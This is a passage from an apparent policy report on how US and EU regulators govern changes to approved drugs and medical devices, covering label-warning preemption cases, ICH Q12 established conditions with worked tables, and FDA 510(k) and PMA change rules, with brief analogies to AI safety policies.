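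On 16 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal, leaving in place a decision that affects 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025). The Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, so other appeals courts may still treat an ambiguous FDA refusal differently.

A year later, the Supreme Court sided with a manufacturer, but under a different law. In Monsanto v. Durnell, it ruled seven to two that patients could not sue over a missing cancer warning on a pesticide when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one, according to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. During the case, the government had compared pesticide makers to generic drug makers because the EPA must approve changes to hazard warnings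 in advance, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup*.

The ruling rests on a clause in the pesticide statute that expressly overrides state requirements. Congress has written no such clause for prescription drugs, so the Wyeth ruling still applies to them. The law firm Dechert expects the pesticide ruling to extend to over-the-counter drugs, which are covered by a similar clause. But the Supreme Court noted in Wyeth that Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it passed that clause in 1997.

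### When a stronger warning does harm

The case for letting companies strengthen warnings on their own is weaker if extra warnings do much harm. The FDA worries about "overwarning", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Fosamax case. If a label lists too many minor risks, doctors may overlook the serious ones. Exaggerated or speculative risks can also discourage people from using a drug that would help them. For example, a woman who stops taking Fosamax for fear of a rare thigh fracture may suffer a different fracture that the drug would have prevented. The justices cited the FDA's reasoning but no measurement of how often this happens, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

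Lawsuits may make the problem worse. A patient injured by a drug can sue over a missing warning, while someone who avoided a useful drug because of an unnecessary warning may never discover the mistake. In 2006 the FDA argued that an approved label should set the maximum warning as well as the minimum, so that state courts could not demand more. The Supreme Court did not defer to that view in the Wyeth case, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without offering a chance to comment. The decision settled the legal question, but unnecessary warnings can still keep patients from useful drugs. The requirements for new information and reasonable evidence therefore matter because they keep a company from listing every risk it can imagine.

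A single change can also make a drug safer in one way and less useful in another. In 2004, at the request of Reglan's maker, the FDA approved an instruction that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks. The limit protects patients from tardive dyskinesia, but it could end treatment for someone who still needs the drug. The regulation's only test for a dosing instruction is whether it is intended to increase safe use. The FDA is warier of intended improvements to devices, as a later section explains. A rule for AI safety policies that depended on whether a change strengthens or weakens the policy would face the same difficulty, because a single change could do both.

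It can be unclear whether a label change strengthens or weakens a warning. In 2008, Merck asked the FDA to approve a precaution about stress fractures, which would have added a warning to the label. But when Merck suggested the term again before the 2011 change, the FDA objected that most doctors understand a stress fracture to be a minor injury. The new text could have made a serious danger sound mild. Because Merck had asked for approval first, the FDA could stop the wording before it reached doctors, but the label's precautions then did not discuss these fractures until 2011.

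## Which parts of an approved drug file are binding?

The FDA approves the exact text of a drug's label, so any new wording is a change. Changes to the manufacturing part of the file are harder to define. That part describes how the company makes and tests the drug, but it also contains years of experiments, results from early batches and explanations of why the company chose one method over another. The company needs to know which of these statements are binding.

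The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry experts write common technical standards, addressed this problem in its Q12 guideline. The regulators adopted it in November 2019. The American edition is the FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021).

### Established conditions and supportive information

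Q12 divides the manufacturing file into established conditions (ECs) and supportive information. An EC is "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality", and a company that changes one must make a filing. Supportive information helps the regulator understand the product and how the company developed it. The company can change this information without a filing.

An appendix to the guideline lists where each kind of information usually appears. The drug's composition, the plants that make it, the order of the manufacturing steps and the specifications are normally binding. Results from individual batches and reports on how the company developed the process are supportive. The two kinds often concern the same subject. For example, a drug's shelf life is binding, while the storage data that justified it are supportive.

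### What happens without a clear line

The FDA's regulation requires companies to report changes to each "condition established" in the approved application, but it does not define the phrase. In its draft guidance *Established Conditions* (2015), the agency acknowledged that there had been no common understanding of it. The agency and the industry had sometimes used "regulatory commitment" instead, but people interpreted that term in different ways too.

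Suppose a file states that the company mixes its powders for 20 minutes, and it now wants to mix them for 22. The company has to make a filing if the 20 minutes is a binding condition, but not if it only describes what the company happened to do. The company must know that it is changing something binding before it can choose one of the FDA's four reporting categories, so it can't use the categories to decide what is binding.

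A company that treats too much of the file as binding sends the FDA unnecessary supplements. If it treats too little as binding, it fails to report changes it should have reported, and an inspector may later cite it. The FDA was also concerned that confusion over what is binding could discourage companies from improving their processes.

Companies can also protect themselves by leaving details out of the file. If the file never mentions the mixing time, a new mixing time cannot contradict it. When the 2015 draft came out, an FDA spokesman said some companies were reluctant to describe their processes more fully because they feared the agency would treat every detail as an established condition, according to FDAnews' *FDA Clarifies When to Report Postapproval CMC Changes*.

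Christopher Downey, a review chief in the FDA's biotechnology office, made a similar observation six years later (Eglovitch, 2021, *FDA sees different tactics were successful in established conditions pilot*). He had seen the level of detail in submissions fall during his almost ten years at the agency, and he thought companies were "afraid to put in something that may then be burdensome to change later".

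Neither official gave figures, and Downey was inferring the companies' motives. But if every detail in a file binds the company, a more informative file takes more work to maintain. That gives the company an incentive to include less detail, which leaves reviewers knowing less about how it makes the drug. AI developers may face the same incentive when they write safety policies, as a later section discusses.

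Q12 is meant to remove the incentive by letting a company describe its process in full while marking only part of the description as binding. In return, the company should keep the description as detailed as before.

### Promises and failures

When the FDA approves a drug, the company often promises to supply more data later, such as results from storage tests that are still running. Q12 classifies these commitments as supportive information, and a company that wants to change one follows separate rules. Unlike established conditions, which cover the drug and how the company makes and tests it, these commitments cover what the company will tell the regulator.

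A company may also fail to follow its own file. If the approved mixing time is 20 minutes and an operator stops the machine after 12, the company has departed from its process rather than changed it. Under Q12, the company handles this deviation according to the rules on good manufacturing practice, and the guideline adds no new filing requirement.

Without this distinction, a company would have to file a supplement for every minor manufacturing error. It might also be tempted to present a missed limit as a small change to the limit, and the limit would then no longer constrain the company.

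### The decision tree

Q12 includes a decision tree for process parameters such as temperature, speed and time. The company first decides whether a parameter could affect the drug's quality, using its own experiments and what it knows from similar products.

The company then asks how serious the effect could be, and whether it has studied a wide enough range of settings to cover the variation it expects in practice. Any parameter whose variation affects a critical property of the drug is a "critical process parameter" and is normally binding. Other parameters are also binding if the company cannot reasonably exclude an effect on quality, so it usually has to treat a parameter it has never studied as binding.

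Finally, the company assesses how risky it would be to change the parameter, given all the other controls on the process, and the level of risk determines the filing. In the United States, a high-risk change needs a PAS, a moderate-risk change needs a CBE-30, and a low-risk change needs a CBE-0 or an entry in the annual report.

A parameter can be critical and still be fairly safe to change. Mixing time is critical because a badly mixed powder produces some tablets with too much of the drug and others with too little. But if the company tests whether each batch is evenly mixed, it will probably catch the problem before the powder becomes tablets. Downey also said of the applications he had seen that calling a parameter critical does not necessarily mean that changing it needs prior approval.

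The company proposes the list, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Under the FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on using the guideline in the United States, the company must also justify what it leaves out. For example, if it wants three of a step's five parameters to be binding, it must explain why the other two should not be.

### Mixing a powder in three ways

The length of the list depends on how much the company knows. Under what Q12 calls a minimal approach, the company has a limited understanding of how its settings affect the drug, so it binds itself to many settings. Under an enhanced approach, it has studied those effects and binds itself mainly to the settings that matter most. Under a performance-based approach, it measures the result as it makes the drug and binds itself mainly to that measurement.

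The FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Annexes* (2021) give an invented example in which a company mixes an active ingredient with three inactive powders in a V-blender, a V-shaped drum that tumbles the powders together. The table gives the approved setting for each item and the US filing needed to change it.

| Item | Minimal | Enhanced | Performance-based |
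|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the active ingredient | 20–50 micrometres; PAS to widen | 5–200 micrometres; CBE-30 to widen | 5–200 micrometres; CBE-30 to widen |
| Moisture in the active ingredient | Below 1 percent; CBE-30 | Not binding | Not binding |
| Specifications of the inactive ingredients | Binding; follow the official compendium | Binding; follow the official compendium | Binding; follow the official compendium |
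| Operating principle of the mixer | PAS | PAS | PAS |
| Type of mixer | V-blender; CBE-30 | V-blender; CBE-0 or annual report | Not binding |
| Batch size | 200 kg; CBE-30 to increase more than tenfold | 200 kg; CBE-0 or annual report to increase more than tenfold | 200–600 kg; CBE-0 or annual report to increase more than tenfold |
| Mixing speed | 20 turns a minute; CBE-30 | 10–20 turns a minute; CBE-30 | Not binding |
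| Mixing time | 20 minutes; CBE-30 | 15–25 minutes; CBE-30 | Not binding |
| Method of testing the mixture | Laboratory test; CBE-30 | Not tested | Online analyser; PAS |
| Limit on unevenness | Below 5 percent; CBE-30 | Not tested | Below 5 percent; CBE-30 |

Under the minimal approach, all ten items are binding. The company has never tried particles outside the range of 20 to 50 micrometres, so it doesn't know whether they would mix evenly or dissolve at the right rate. It therefore needs a PAS to widen the range.

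Under the enhanced approach, the company has tested particles from 5 to 200 micrometres and found that they dissolve equally well and still mix evenly, so the approved range is wider and going beyond it requires only a CBE-30. The company has also found that moisture, within the range it studied, does not affect how the powder flows, so moisture is removed from the list of binding items. The test of the mixture is also removed because the company now understands how likely the powders are to separate, which leaves seven binding items.

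The company that wanted to mix for 22 minutes would need to file a CBE-30 under the minimal approach. Under the enhanced approach, it could make the change without a filing because 22 minutes is within the approved range.

Under the performance-based approach, an analyser checks the mixture with near-infrared light while the machine is running, and the company adjusts the speed and time in response. The speed, the time and the type of mixer are no longer binding. The test and its limit are binding again, which makes six binding items.

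In going from seven items to six, the company has exchanged one kind of control for another. Replacing the analyser's method needs a PAS, while replacing the laboratory test under the minimal approach needed only a CBE-30. The stricter treatment makes sense because the company now relies on the analyser instead of several fixed settings, so a poor replacement could do more damage.

More knowledge doesn't always shorten the list or lower the category. Another example in the FDA's annexes is an antibody that a company grows in living cells. After studying the effect of temperature, the company can widen the approved range from 37–38°C to 36–39°C and use a CBE-30 instead of a PAS for later changes. But experiments confirm that another input, labelled "Y", strongly affects the antibody, so changing it still needs a PAS under the enhanced approach. The test for microbes stays in the strictest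 category under all three approaches, because contamination at that stage could be severe however well the company understands its process.

### The lifecycle document

The company lists its established conditions in a product lifecycle management document, together with the filing needed to change each one. The document also covers the company's commitments and any regulator-approved plans for future changes. Q12 recommends that inspectors have the latest version so they can see what is currently binding.

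The FDA's draft guidance includes a sample for a tablet similar to the one in the powder example. Each entry gives the page of the application where the company justifies it. For a batch size of 200 kg, an increase of up to ten times goes in the annual report, and a larger increase needs a CBE-0. If the company doesn't specify which filing a change needs, the usual regulations and guidance apply.

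Proposing a list is voluntary, and the list can cover the whole manufacturing file or a single step. If a company proposes nothing, the established conditions are those that the FDA would typically recognise under its regulations and guidance. Every approved drug therefore has established conditions, even if no one has listed them in one place. Q12 lets the company and the FDA agree on a different list, supported by evidence about the particular drug.

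The agreed list may not suit another plant. A company that adds a manufacturing site has to reassess the relevant conditions, and the FDA considers whether the new site should get the same flexibility. A short list is justified partly because the people running the process can manage changes well, and staff at a new site may be less able to.

Once the FDA has approved a list, the company can file a CBE-0 to add a condition that gives more assurance of quality. It generally needs a PAS to remove a condition or lower its category. Similarly, a company can add a label warning with a CBE-0 but generally needs a PAS to remove one.

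These US details come from draft guidance on how companies should propose established conditions. The FDA published the draft in May 2021, and its website still listed it as "not for implementation" in April 2026. Q12 itself is final, and the FDA has been approving established conditions since before it issued the draft.

### Changes that companies only record

Q12's lowest tier covers changes that companies record but don't report. The company assesses and documents these changes under its quality system, and inspectors may check the records. The FDA receives a description of a change that is included in an annual report, but it may never learn of a change in the lowest tier unless an inspector checks the records.

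In the powder example, moisture moves into this tier under the enhanced approach. If the company later accepts a slightly damper ingredient, it has to assess the effect and keep a record, but it does not have to tell the FDA.

The FDA's draft makes a partial exception for laboratory test methods. If a company modifies a method without a filing, it should include a copy of the new version in its annual report. The agency normally doesn't review these copies, but it can if it finds that the company has in fact changed an established condition.

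This tier works only if the company judges its own changes well. Q12 therefore calls for an effective quality system, but the FDA relies mainly on routine inspections and does not require a special one before a company starts using the guideline. If inspectors find that a company manages changes badly, the FDA may require stricter conditions or reporting categories until the company has fixed the problem. That penalty is sensible, but the company may have been misjudging its changes for some time before the inspection.

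### The FDA's pilot

The FDA announced a pilot programme in 2019 to practise reviewing proposed lists. It accepted ten requests, and by July 2021 it had approved six of the applications, as Eglovitch reported. Two were pending, and the companies had not yet submitted the other two.

Downey said the companies had taken very different approaches. Some proposed established conditions without reporting categories, and some proposals were more complex than the examples in the guideline. AstraZeneca, one of the companies, went through three rounds of questions and a teleconference. Much of the discussion was about its quality system.

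*A Vision for ICH Q12* (Lo Surdo, Cauchon and colleagues, 2021) presents results from several companies. GSK scored each parameter of one antibody purification step by how severely it could affect the product. It treated parameters with high scores as binding and those with low scores as not binding. For parameters with middle scores, it checked its data and treated them as binding if the data were missing. This reduced 21 registered items to seven established conditions.

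Pfizer's approved list covered the whole manufacturing file of a drug. Compared with the FDA's general guidance, it moved 107 parameters into the record-only tier, 65 for laboratory tests and 42 for the synthesis of the active ingredient. Changes to 18 of those 42 would otherwise have needed prior approval. Changes to 35 broader test parameters, such as the choice of solvent, still needed a CBE-30.

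The Swiss company Sandoz achieved a smaller reduction of 19 percent in one biologics application, according to the Pink Sheet's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight*. The trade publication found that most companies that used Q12 in their US applications won reduced oversight of later changes.

These results come from companies that volunteered and probably chose products they understood well. They show that the FDA will agree to a much shorter list when a company has the evidence to support it, but not how much time the companies saved or whether the drugs stayed as good after later changes.

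### Why few companies have used it

The best figures on wider use come from an industry survey by Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles*. In the spring of 2024, the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association sent a questionnaire to 66 member companies, and 60 replied, including 42 Japanese companies and 17 affiliates of foreign companies. The survey covered applications for new drugs since November 2019, including those filed by parent companies and affiliates abroad.

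| Region | Companies that filed applications | Companies that defined established conditions | Applications with established conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 4 | 5 of about 85 |
| European Union | 20 | 1 | 3 of 107 |
| Japan | 39 | 11 | 64 of 191 |

No Japanese company had defined established conditions in a US or European application. The most common reason in both regions was that the regulator did not require it. Some companies did not understand the concept well or saw no clear benefit, and some feared that an unfamiliar proposal would delay the review.

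That fear is reasonable for a new drug. A delay of a few months postpones the launch, but the benefit comes years later, when the company wants to change something. The risk is smaller once the drug is on sale. Seven companies had defined established conditions in 19 US filings made after approval, while four had done so in five applications made before approval. Nakayama and colleagues expect use to grow mainly through filings made after approval.

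Agreeing a list also has limited benefit, because the company still has to assess each change and produce the same data as before. It gains only a lower reporting category for some changes and more certainty about which category applies.

Some companies would rather not fix the category in advance. For the United States, 14 of 32 respondents preferred to decide it when they planned the change, while ten preferred to settle it during the review of the application. By the time a company makes a change, it may know more about the risk than it did at approval. Under Q12, companies should review their lists periodically to account for this, but revising a list may require a PAS.

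Since 2005, applications in Japan have had to mark which filing a later change to each item would need. Companies there were already doing something similar to Q12, so the higher figure for Japan doesn't mean that Japanese companies are more enthusiastic about it. Even so, 17 of the 31 reasons companies gave for not defining established conditions in Japan were that they had not assessed their parameters in the way the decision tree requires.

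The survey ended in 2024 and covers only members of one association and their affiliates, and the US figure is based on 21 companies. But the results are so low that a somewhat different sample would probably still show that most companies applying for US approval of new drugs rely on the FDA's default rules. Only 5 of 34 respondents had firm plans to define established conditions in future US applications, although another 13 were considering it.

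### The conflict with European law

Companies in Europe also faced a legal obstacle. According to PharmTech, the European Commission discovered in the final stages of drafting Q12 that the EU could not apply parts of it without changing its legislation. EU law calls changes to approved medicines "variations" and has its own risk-based categories for them. Type II variations need prior approval, while Types IB and IA correspond roughly to Q12's notifications for moderate-risk and low-risk changes.

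The European Commission's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) explained how Q12 conflicted with EU law. The general idea of established conditions matched existing EU practice, since companies already had to report changes to certain information. But Q12 also lets a company use its own evidence to propose what is binding and which category applies to a change, while EU law set both by general rules. EU law took precedence, and regulators could not recognise a lifecycle document because the legislation did not mention one.

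An amended EU regulation has applied since January 2025, and new guidelines on the categories took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. Companies can now submit an optional lifecycle document as a Type II variation. The plants it covers must comply with good manufacturing practice and manage changes effectively.

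Under the EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026), a company must still use the reporting category in the EU guidelines, even if its lifecycle document lists a different one. It must also report a change to any legally binding element, whether or not the document includes that element. A company can therefore keep one lifecycle document for the US and the EU, but a lower category negotiated with the FDA has no effect in the EU.

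## When does a changed device need new FDA review?

A drug company chooses among four filings for a change, but the maker of a cleared device decides only whether the change needs a new 510(k). Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it does if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the device's intended use. The company then may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. If the change doesn't need a new 510(k), the company explains why in an internal record, called a letter to file, and can go ahead.

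Cleared devices have no equivalent of the CBE-30 or the annual report. The FDA can spot a drug company's mistake in treating a moderate change as minor when it reads the next annual report. But if a device company wrongly writes a letter to file instead of submitting a 510(k), the agency may not learn of the change until it inspects the company or receives a 510(k) for a later change.

Manufacturing also matters less in device review than in drug review. In a webinar on its current guidance, the FDA (2017) said that, with a few exceptions, it does not review manufacturing as part of a 510(k). A new manufacturing method still matters if it changes the device. For example, a company that starts stamping a metal part instead of machining it may need a different grade of steel and different tolerances, and should assess both changes.

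The regulation does not define "significantly" or "major", and companies and the FDA have sometimes read these words differently. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends how to apply them, using flowcharts and more than 30 invented examples. It covers every kind of change except software changes, which have their own guidance.

### Intended improvements

The company first asks whether it is making the change to significantly improve the device's safety or effectiveness, for example to get better results for patients or to respond to a known risk or reports of injuries. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k), regardless of the rest of the guidance.

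Even an improvement may have to wait for review, because the regulation covers changes that could significantly "affect" a device, and an effect can be good or bad. A company that expects a change to make patients much safer has implicitly conceded that the change crosses the threshold. A change large enough to help may also do harm that the company has not foreseen.

One of the guidance's examples is a biliary stent, a small tube that holds a bile duct open. The manufacturer thickens the stent's wire so that it will break less often. The wire's thickness is critical to how the stent performs, so the company needs a new 510(k). A thicker wire might, for instance, make the stent stiffer and harder to put in place.

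The same applies to an improvement the company did not intend. During the FDA's webinar, a caller asked about a change that seemed harmless but significantly improved the device's performance in testing. The agency answered that a significant effect in either direction probably requires a new 510(k).

The rule delays better devices and gives companies a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for a redesigned implant, which could fail in new ways, but they are harder to justify for a simple fix to a known danger.

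### Assessing the risk

If the company does not intend a significant improvement, it assesses whether the change could still have a significant effect. A new 510(k) is likely if the assessment finds a new risk or a significantly modified one. The guidance defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

A new risk is a hazard or hazardous situation that the original device did not have, and whose risk level would be unacceptable without safeguards. A change significantly modifies an existing risk if it alters the risk's score, its acceptability category or how long the harm would last. The company should focus on risks that scientific evidence supports, and can disregard those that are both very unlikely and minor.

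The guidance illustrates this with a device that heats fluid. Customers complain that the device is too slow, so the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater, which also raises the highest temperature the fluid can reach. The company had rated the risk of burns, before any safeguards, as "tolerable but undesirable". With the new heater that rating becomes "unacceptable", so the company needs a new 510(k), even if an added safeguard would bring the final risk back to an acceptable level, because the FDA has not reviewed whether the safeguard works.

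The company must also consider effectiveness. In another example, the maker of a device for treating mild wrinkles around the eyes wants to promote it for severe wrinkles on the chest. The company finds no additional danger, but the device may be much less effective for that use, which alone requires a new 510(k).

Whether a changed device needs new review depends on the importance of the changed part as well as the size of the change. In an endoscope, a tube that doctors use to look inside the body, widening the working channel by one millimetre is more likely to matter than making the whole tube one millimetre longer. Similarly, a ventilator's pump is more critical than its outer case.

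Under this method, the company usually sets its own risk scores and decides what level is acceptable, so two companies could reach different answers about the same change. When webinar callers asked for a clearer definition of "significant", the FDA said it had deliberately avoided a specific number or percentage because devices vary so much. That is a fair reason, but the lack of a number makes it harder for an inspector to challenge a company's decision.

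### Why passing tests is not enough

The company then tests the changed device. If it has decided that it doesn't need a new 510(k), successful routine tests confirm that decision, but the company reconsiders it if the results are unexpected. If the assessment shows that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company needs a new 510(k) even if the device passes every test. In the webinar, an official told a caller who was switching plastic suppliers that a company can't necessarily "test out" of a new 510(k). The FDA takes the same position on drug changes.

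In one FDA example, a company makes a urinary catheter several millimetres longer so that it connects more easily to a collection bag. The company expects no new risk and the catheter passes its usual tests, so the company writes a letter to file. In a second example, the maker of a patient monitor installs a more sensitive circuit and expects no significant effect, but tests on a simulator produce results it cannot immediately explain. The maker then has to reconsider whether it needs a new 510(k).

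A new 510(k) is likely if the changed device needs different test methods or pass marks to produce the expected results. It is also likely if the company needs clinical data because laboratory tests are insufficient.

### A change to the instructions

A guidewire is a thin wire that doctors thread through a blood vessel to steer a catheter. In one of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer does not change the wire but adds instructions for reaching types of blood vessel that the label did not mention before.

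The first question in the flowchart is whether the company is changing the indications for use, which state the conditions and patients the device is for. It is not, and it is not changing a contraindication, warning or precaution either. But the new text does affect the directions for use, which leads to further questions. The wire is not becoming reusable or moving from prescription to over-the-counter sale, and the company is doing more than making the text easier to read. Doctors will still use the wire to treat similar patients with the same diseases.

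The last question is whether the change creates or significantly modifies a risk. The additional vessels are more twisted, which makes several kinds of failure significantly more likely, so the company needs a new 510(k). A change of a few sentences can therefore require new review because it changes what doctors do with the device.

Narrowing a device's use is usually easier. A company with clearance for three uses can drop one without a new 510(k), because the FDA has already reviewed the other two.

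It also matters whether a change adds or removes a warning. Some patients have antibodies that interfere with certain laboratory tests and cause false results. If the maker of such a test removes a warning about this from the label without fixing the test, it needs a new 510(k). If it adds a warning that a newly approved drug may interfere with the test, it can write a letter to file.

The guidance is less clear about warnings revised in response to injuries. It tells manufacturers to revise warnings promptly as they learn from users, and says such revisions generally need no new 510(k). But under the guidance's first question, a change made in response to injuries probably does need one. When a caller to the webinar pointed out the apparent conflict, the FDA official had no immediate answer and asked her to send in the question.

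Adding a contraindication normally requires a new 510(k). But when a company learns of a danger that users need to know about at once, the FDA does not intend to object if the company changes the label immediately, tells existing users as fast as it can and submits a 510(k) marked "change being effected". This exception resembles the CBE-0 for drug warnings but covers only contraindications.

A manufacturer must get clearance before deleting a contraindication from a device's labeling. In the guidance's example, a physical restraint is contraindicated for people who weigh less than 100 pounds, because some of them have suffered life-threatening injuries. Deleting that contraindication would expand the restraint's use to the people most at risk.

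### A new plastic for a catheter

A manufacturer wants to switch a catheter from polymer A to polymer B. Following the flowchart for materials, the company confirms that the material is changing and that it will touch the patient's tissue or fluids. It then finds that polymer B's different chemistry creates a new biocompatibility risk, meaning the body might react badly to it.

The company may still avoid a new 510(k) if it has used the same material in a similar device of its own that the FDA has cleared or approved. The guidance gives four versions of the example:

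| Changed device | Earlier use of polymer B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter | Only in a competitor's catheter | New 510(k) |
| Catheter | In the company's own catheter, with the same processing, contact and performance specifications | Letter to file |
| Catheter in prolonged contact with blood | In the company's own device, in brief contact with skin | New 510(k) |
| Device in brief contact with skin | In the company's own device, in prolonged contact with blood, with the same performance specifications | Letter to file |

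A competitor's catheter does not help because the company usually doesn't know the material's exact formulation or how the competitor processed it. The last two versions differ because blood contact is riskier than skin contact. If polymer B is safe in prolonged contact with blood, it should be safe on the skin for a short time, but the reverse does not follow.

The earlier clearance does not settle the question if the new material was processed differently, for example if the company's earlier catheter used an extruded form and the current one is moulded. Even when the earlier clearance does settle it, the company still has to ask whether the material could affect the device's performance, such as by making it weaker. If so, the company also goes through the engineering questions.

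### How small changes add up

A company compares each change to a device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), even if it has modified the device several times since. This baseline is fixed, as it is for the tablet fillers described earlier. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997) already included this rule, under which the "sum of the incremental changes" could trigger a new submission.

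In this invented example, the FDA has cleared an infusion pump with a dose error of up to 3 percent. The company has good evidence that an increase in that error of up to 2 percentage points could not significantly affect patients, but that a larger one could. It then makes three successive changes, each making the pump a little less accurate.

| Version | Change | Maximum dose error | Increase since the previous version | Increase since the cleared version |
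|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (cleared version) | 3.0% | – | – |
| B | New motor | 3.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| C | New tubing | 4.5% | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| D | New battery | 5.4% | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

Every change stays within the limit if the company compares each version only with the one before. But version D exceeds the limit when compared with version A, so it needs a new 510(k).

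A company that makes several changes at once should assess them both separately and together. If it introduced the motor, tubing and battery on the same day, each would add less than one point, but the total would still be 2.4. The real combined effect may differ from this sum, since a new motor might also drain the battery faster.

When one of several changes needs a new 510(k), the company can still make the others immediately, provided they work independently of it. In the pump example, the company could sell version C while the FDA reviewed version D.

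The submission for version D should also describe earlier changes that involve details a first 510(k) would have contained. For example, it should include a revised warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board. Once the FDA clears version D, it becomes the new baseline, so a later 510(k) for version E need not list the changes in B and C, as an official explained in the webinar.

The baseline is the version of the device described in the 510(k) that the FDA cleared. If a company submits the 510(k) in April and the FDA clears it in September, any change the company made over the summer counts as a change from the April version.

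Some companies send the FDA a "catch-up" 510(k) describing accumulated changes, none of which required a submission on its own. The agency knows of this practice but does not require it. A device can therefore go years without a new submission as long as its total change stays below the threshold, and the company itself tracks that total.

### Letters to file

For a change below the threshold, the FDA relies on the company's quality system, as it does for drug changes that companies only record. The company's letter to file should describe the change and the reason for it, compare the device with the last cleared version, and explain why a new 510(k) is unnecessary. The explanation should let an outsider follow the reasoning, which "yes" and "no" answers on the flowchart don't do by themselves.

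The FDA's guidance includes two model letters. One is about a page long and covers a company that has bought a product and wants to put its own name and logo on the label. The other covers a tube used in heart surgery that will now come with an uncoated guidewire because the supplier has stopped making the coated version.

The second letter contains more explanation. The tips of the old wire were already uncoated, so blood already touched the same steel. The company had also sold a similar product with an uncoated wire, and it had confirmed with the supplier that the steel was the same. It tested how the bare wire moved through the other parts and found no unexpected problems. The letter cites a document for each point so that an inspector can check it.

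The FDA wrote this guidance for an earlier quality rule, which the Quality Management System Regulation replaced on 2 February 2026. The new regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, but it encourages manufacturers to check the current rule when they use the 2017 guidance.

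### Changes to software

The companion guidance, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), applies the same legal threshold. Its flowchart begins with two kinds of change that usually need only a letter to file: a security patch that has no other effect on the device, and a fix that restores the device to its last cleared specification. For example, if a laboratory system cuts off a patient sample's number when it encounters an invalid character, but the specification says how to handle such characters, the company can usually correct the error without a new 510(k).

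The next questions concern risk. A new 510(k) is likely if the change creates or modifies a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively. Serious harm includes death, permanent impairment and injuries that need professional medical treatment. Software tends to fail systematically rather than at random, so a company often can't estimate the probability of harm. In that case, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

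A new 510(k) is also likely to be required if the company has to add or alter a safeguard against serious harm. The guidance gives two examples involving a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by too much, sometimes causing false alarms that distract surgeons. In the first, the company allows the instrument's tip to move further before the robot stops. It needs a new 510(k) even though the company's own analysis showed that the wider limit is safe. In the second, the company improves how the software calculates the movement but keeps the limit, so the question about safeguards does not trigger a new 510(k).

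Making an alarm more informative can also require a new 510(k). For example, if a manufacturer replaces an infusion pump's single blocked-line alarm with two that show which side of the pump the blockage is on, it needs one because the alarm protects patients from serious harm.

The final question in the flowchart is whether the change could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job. For example, a company that makes a laboratory analyser 20 percent faster by shortening the chemical reaction needs a new 510(k), because the results may become less reliable. It probably does not need one for a 5 percent gain from moving samples into position faster, because that does not affect the results.

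Companies should also watch for maintenance work that changes a device more than they intended. Rewriting a program's core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the program's claimed performance stays the same. A company that expects to update an AI device repeatedly can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the next section explains.

### More categories for high-risk devices

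High-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators, have graded rules more like those for drugs. Under 21 CFR 814.39, a company with a premarket approval (PMA) generally must get FDA approval of a supplement before making a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. This threshold omits the word "significantly", so it covers smaller changes than the threshold for cleared devices. The company is mainly responsible for deciding whether it needs a supplement.

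The FDA user-fee law divides the supplements that need prior approval into several types, and the regulation allows less demanding procedures for some changes.

| Filing | Typical change | When the company may sell the changed device |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | After the FDA approves it |
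| 180-day supplement | Another significant change, for example in materials, design, software or labelling | After the FDA approves it |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change in design, software, sterilisation or labelling | After the FDA approves it |
| Special supplement | A stronger warning or an added quality test, based on new information | When the FDA acknowledges receipt |
| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing methods that affects safety or effectiveness | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA finds it inadequate |
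| Annual report | A change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | After the company's own assessment |

If the maker of a defibrillator wants to offer it to a new group of patients and needs a clinical trial to show that it helps them, the company files a panel-track supplement, named after the panels of outside experts that the FDA can consult. A new casing material could go into a 180-day supplement. For a small software change, the company could request a real-time supplement, in which its staff and the FDA's discuss the change in a meeting or similar forum.

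The special supplement works much like a drug company's CBE-0, and the 30-day notice resembles a CBE-30 but covers only manufacturing changes. If the FDA finds the notice inadequate, it tells the company what is missing and requires a 135-day supplement. The time the FDA has already spent counts towards the 135 days if the notice was complete enough to serve as a supplement.

The company must tell the FDA 30 days before it starts using a new welding method that affects the defibrillator's safety. If the maker of a cleared device changed its welding, it would either need a new 510(k) or not have to tell the FDA at all. Cleared devices face lighter rules because they pose less risk, but as a result the FDA learns much less about how they change. More filings do not guarantee better decisions, and a later section looks at high-risk devices that failed after the FDA had approved changes to them.

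### The dispute over "could"

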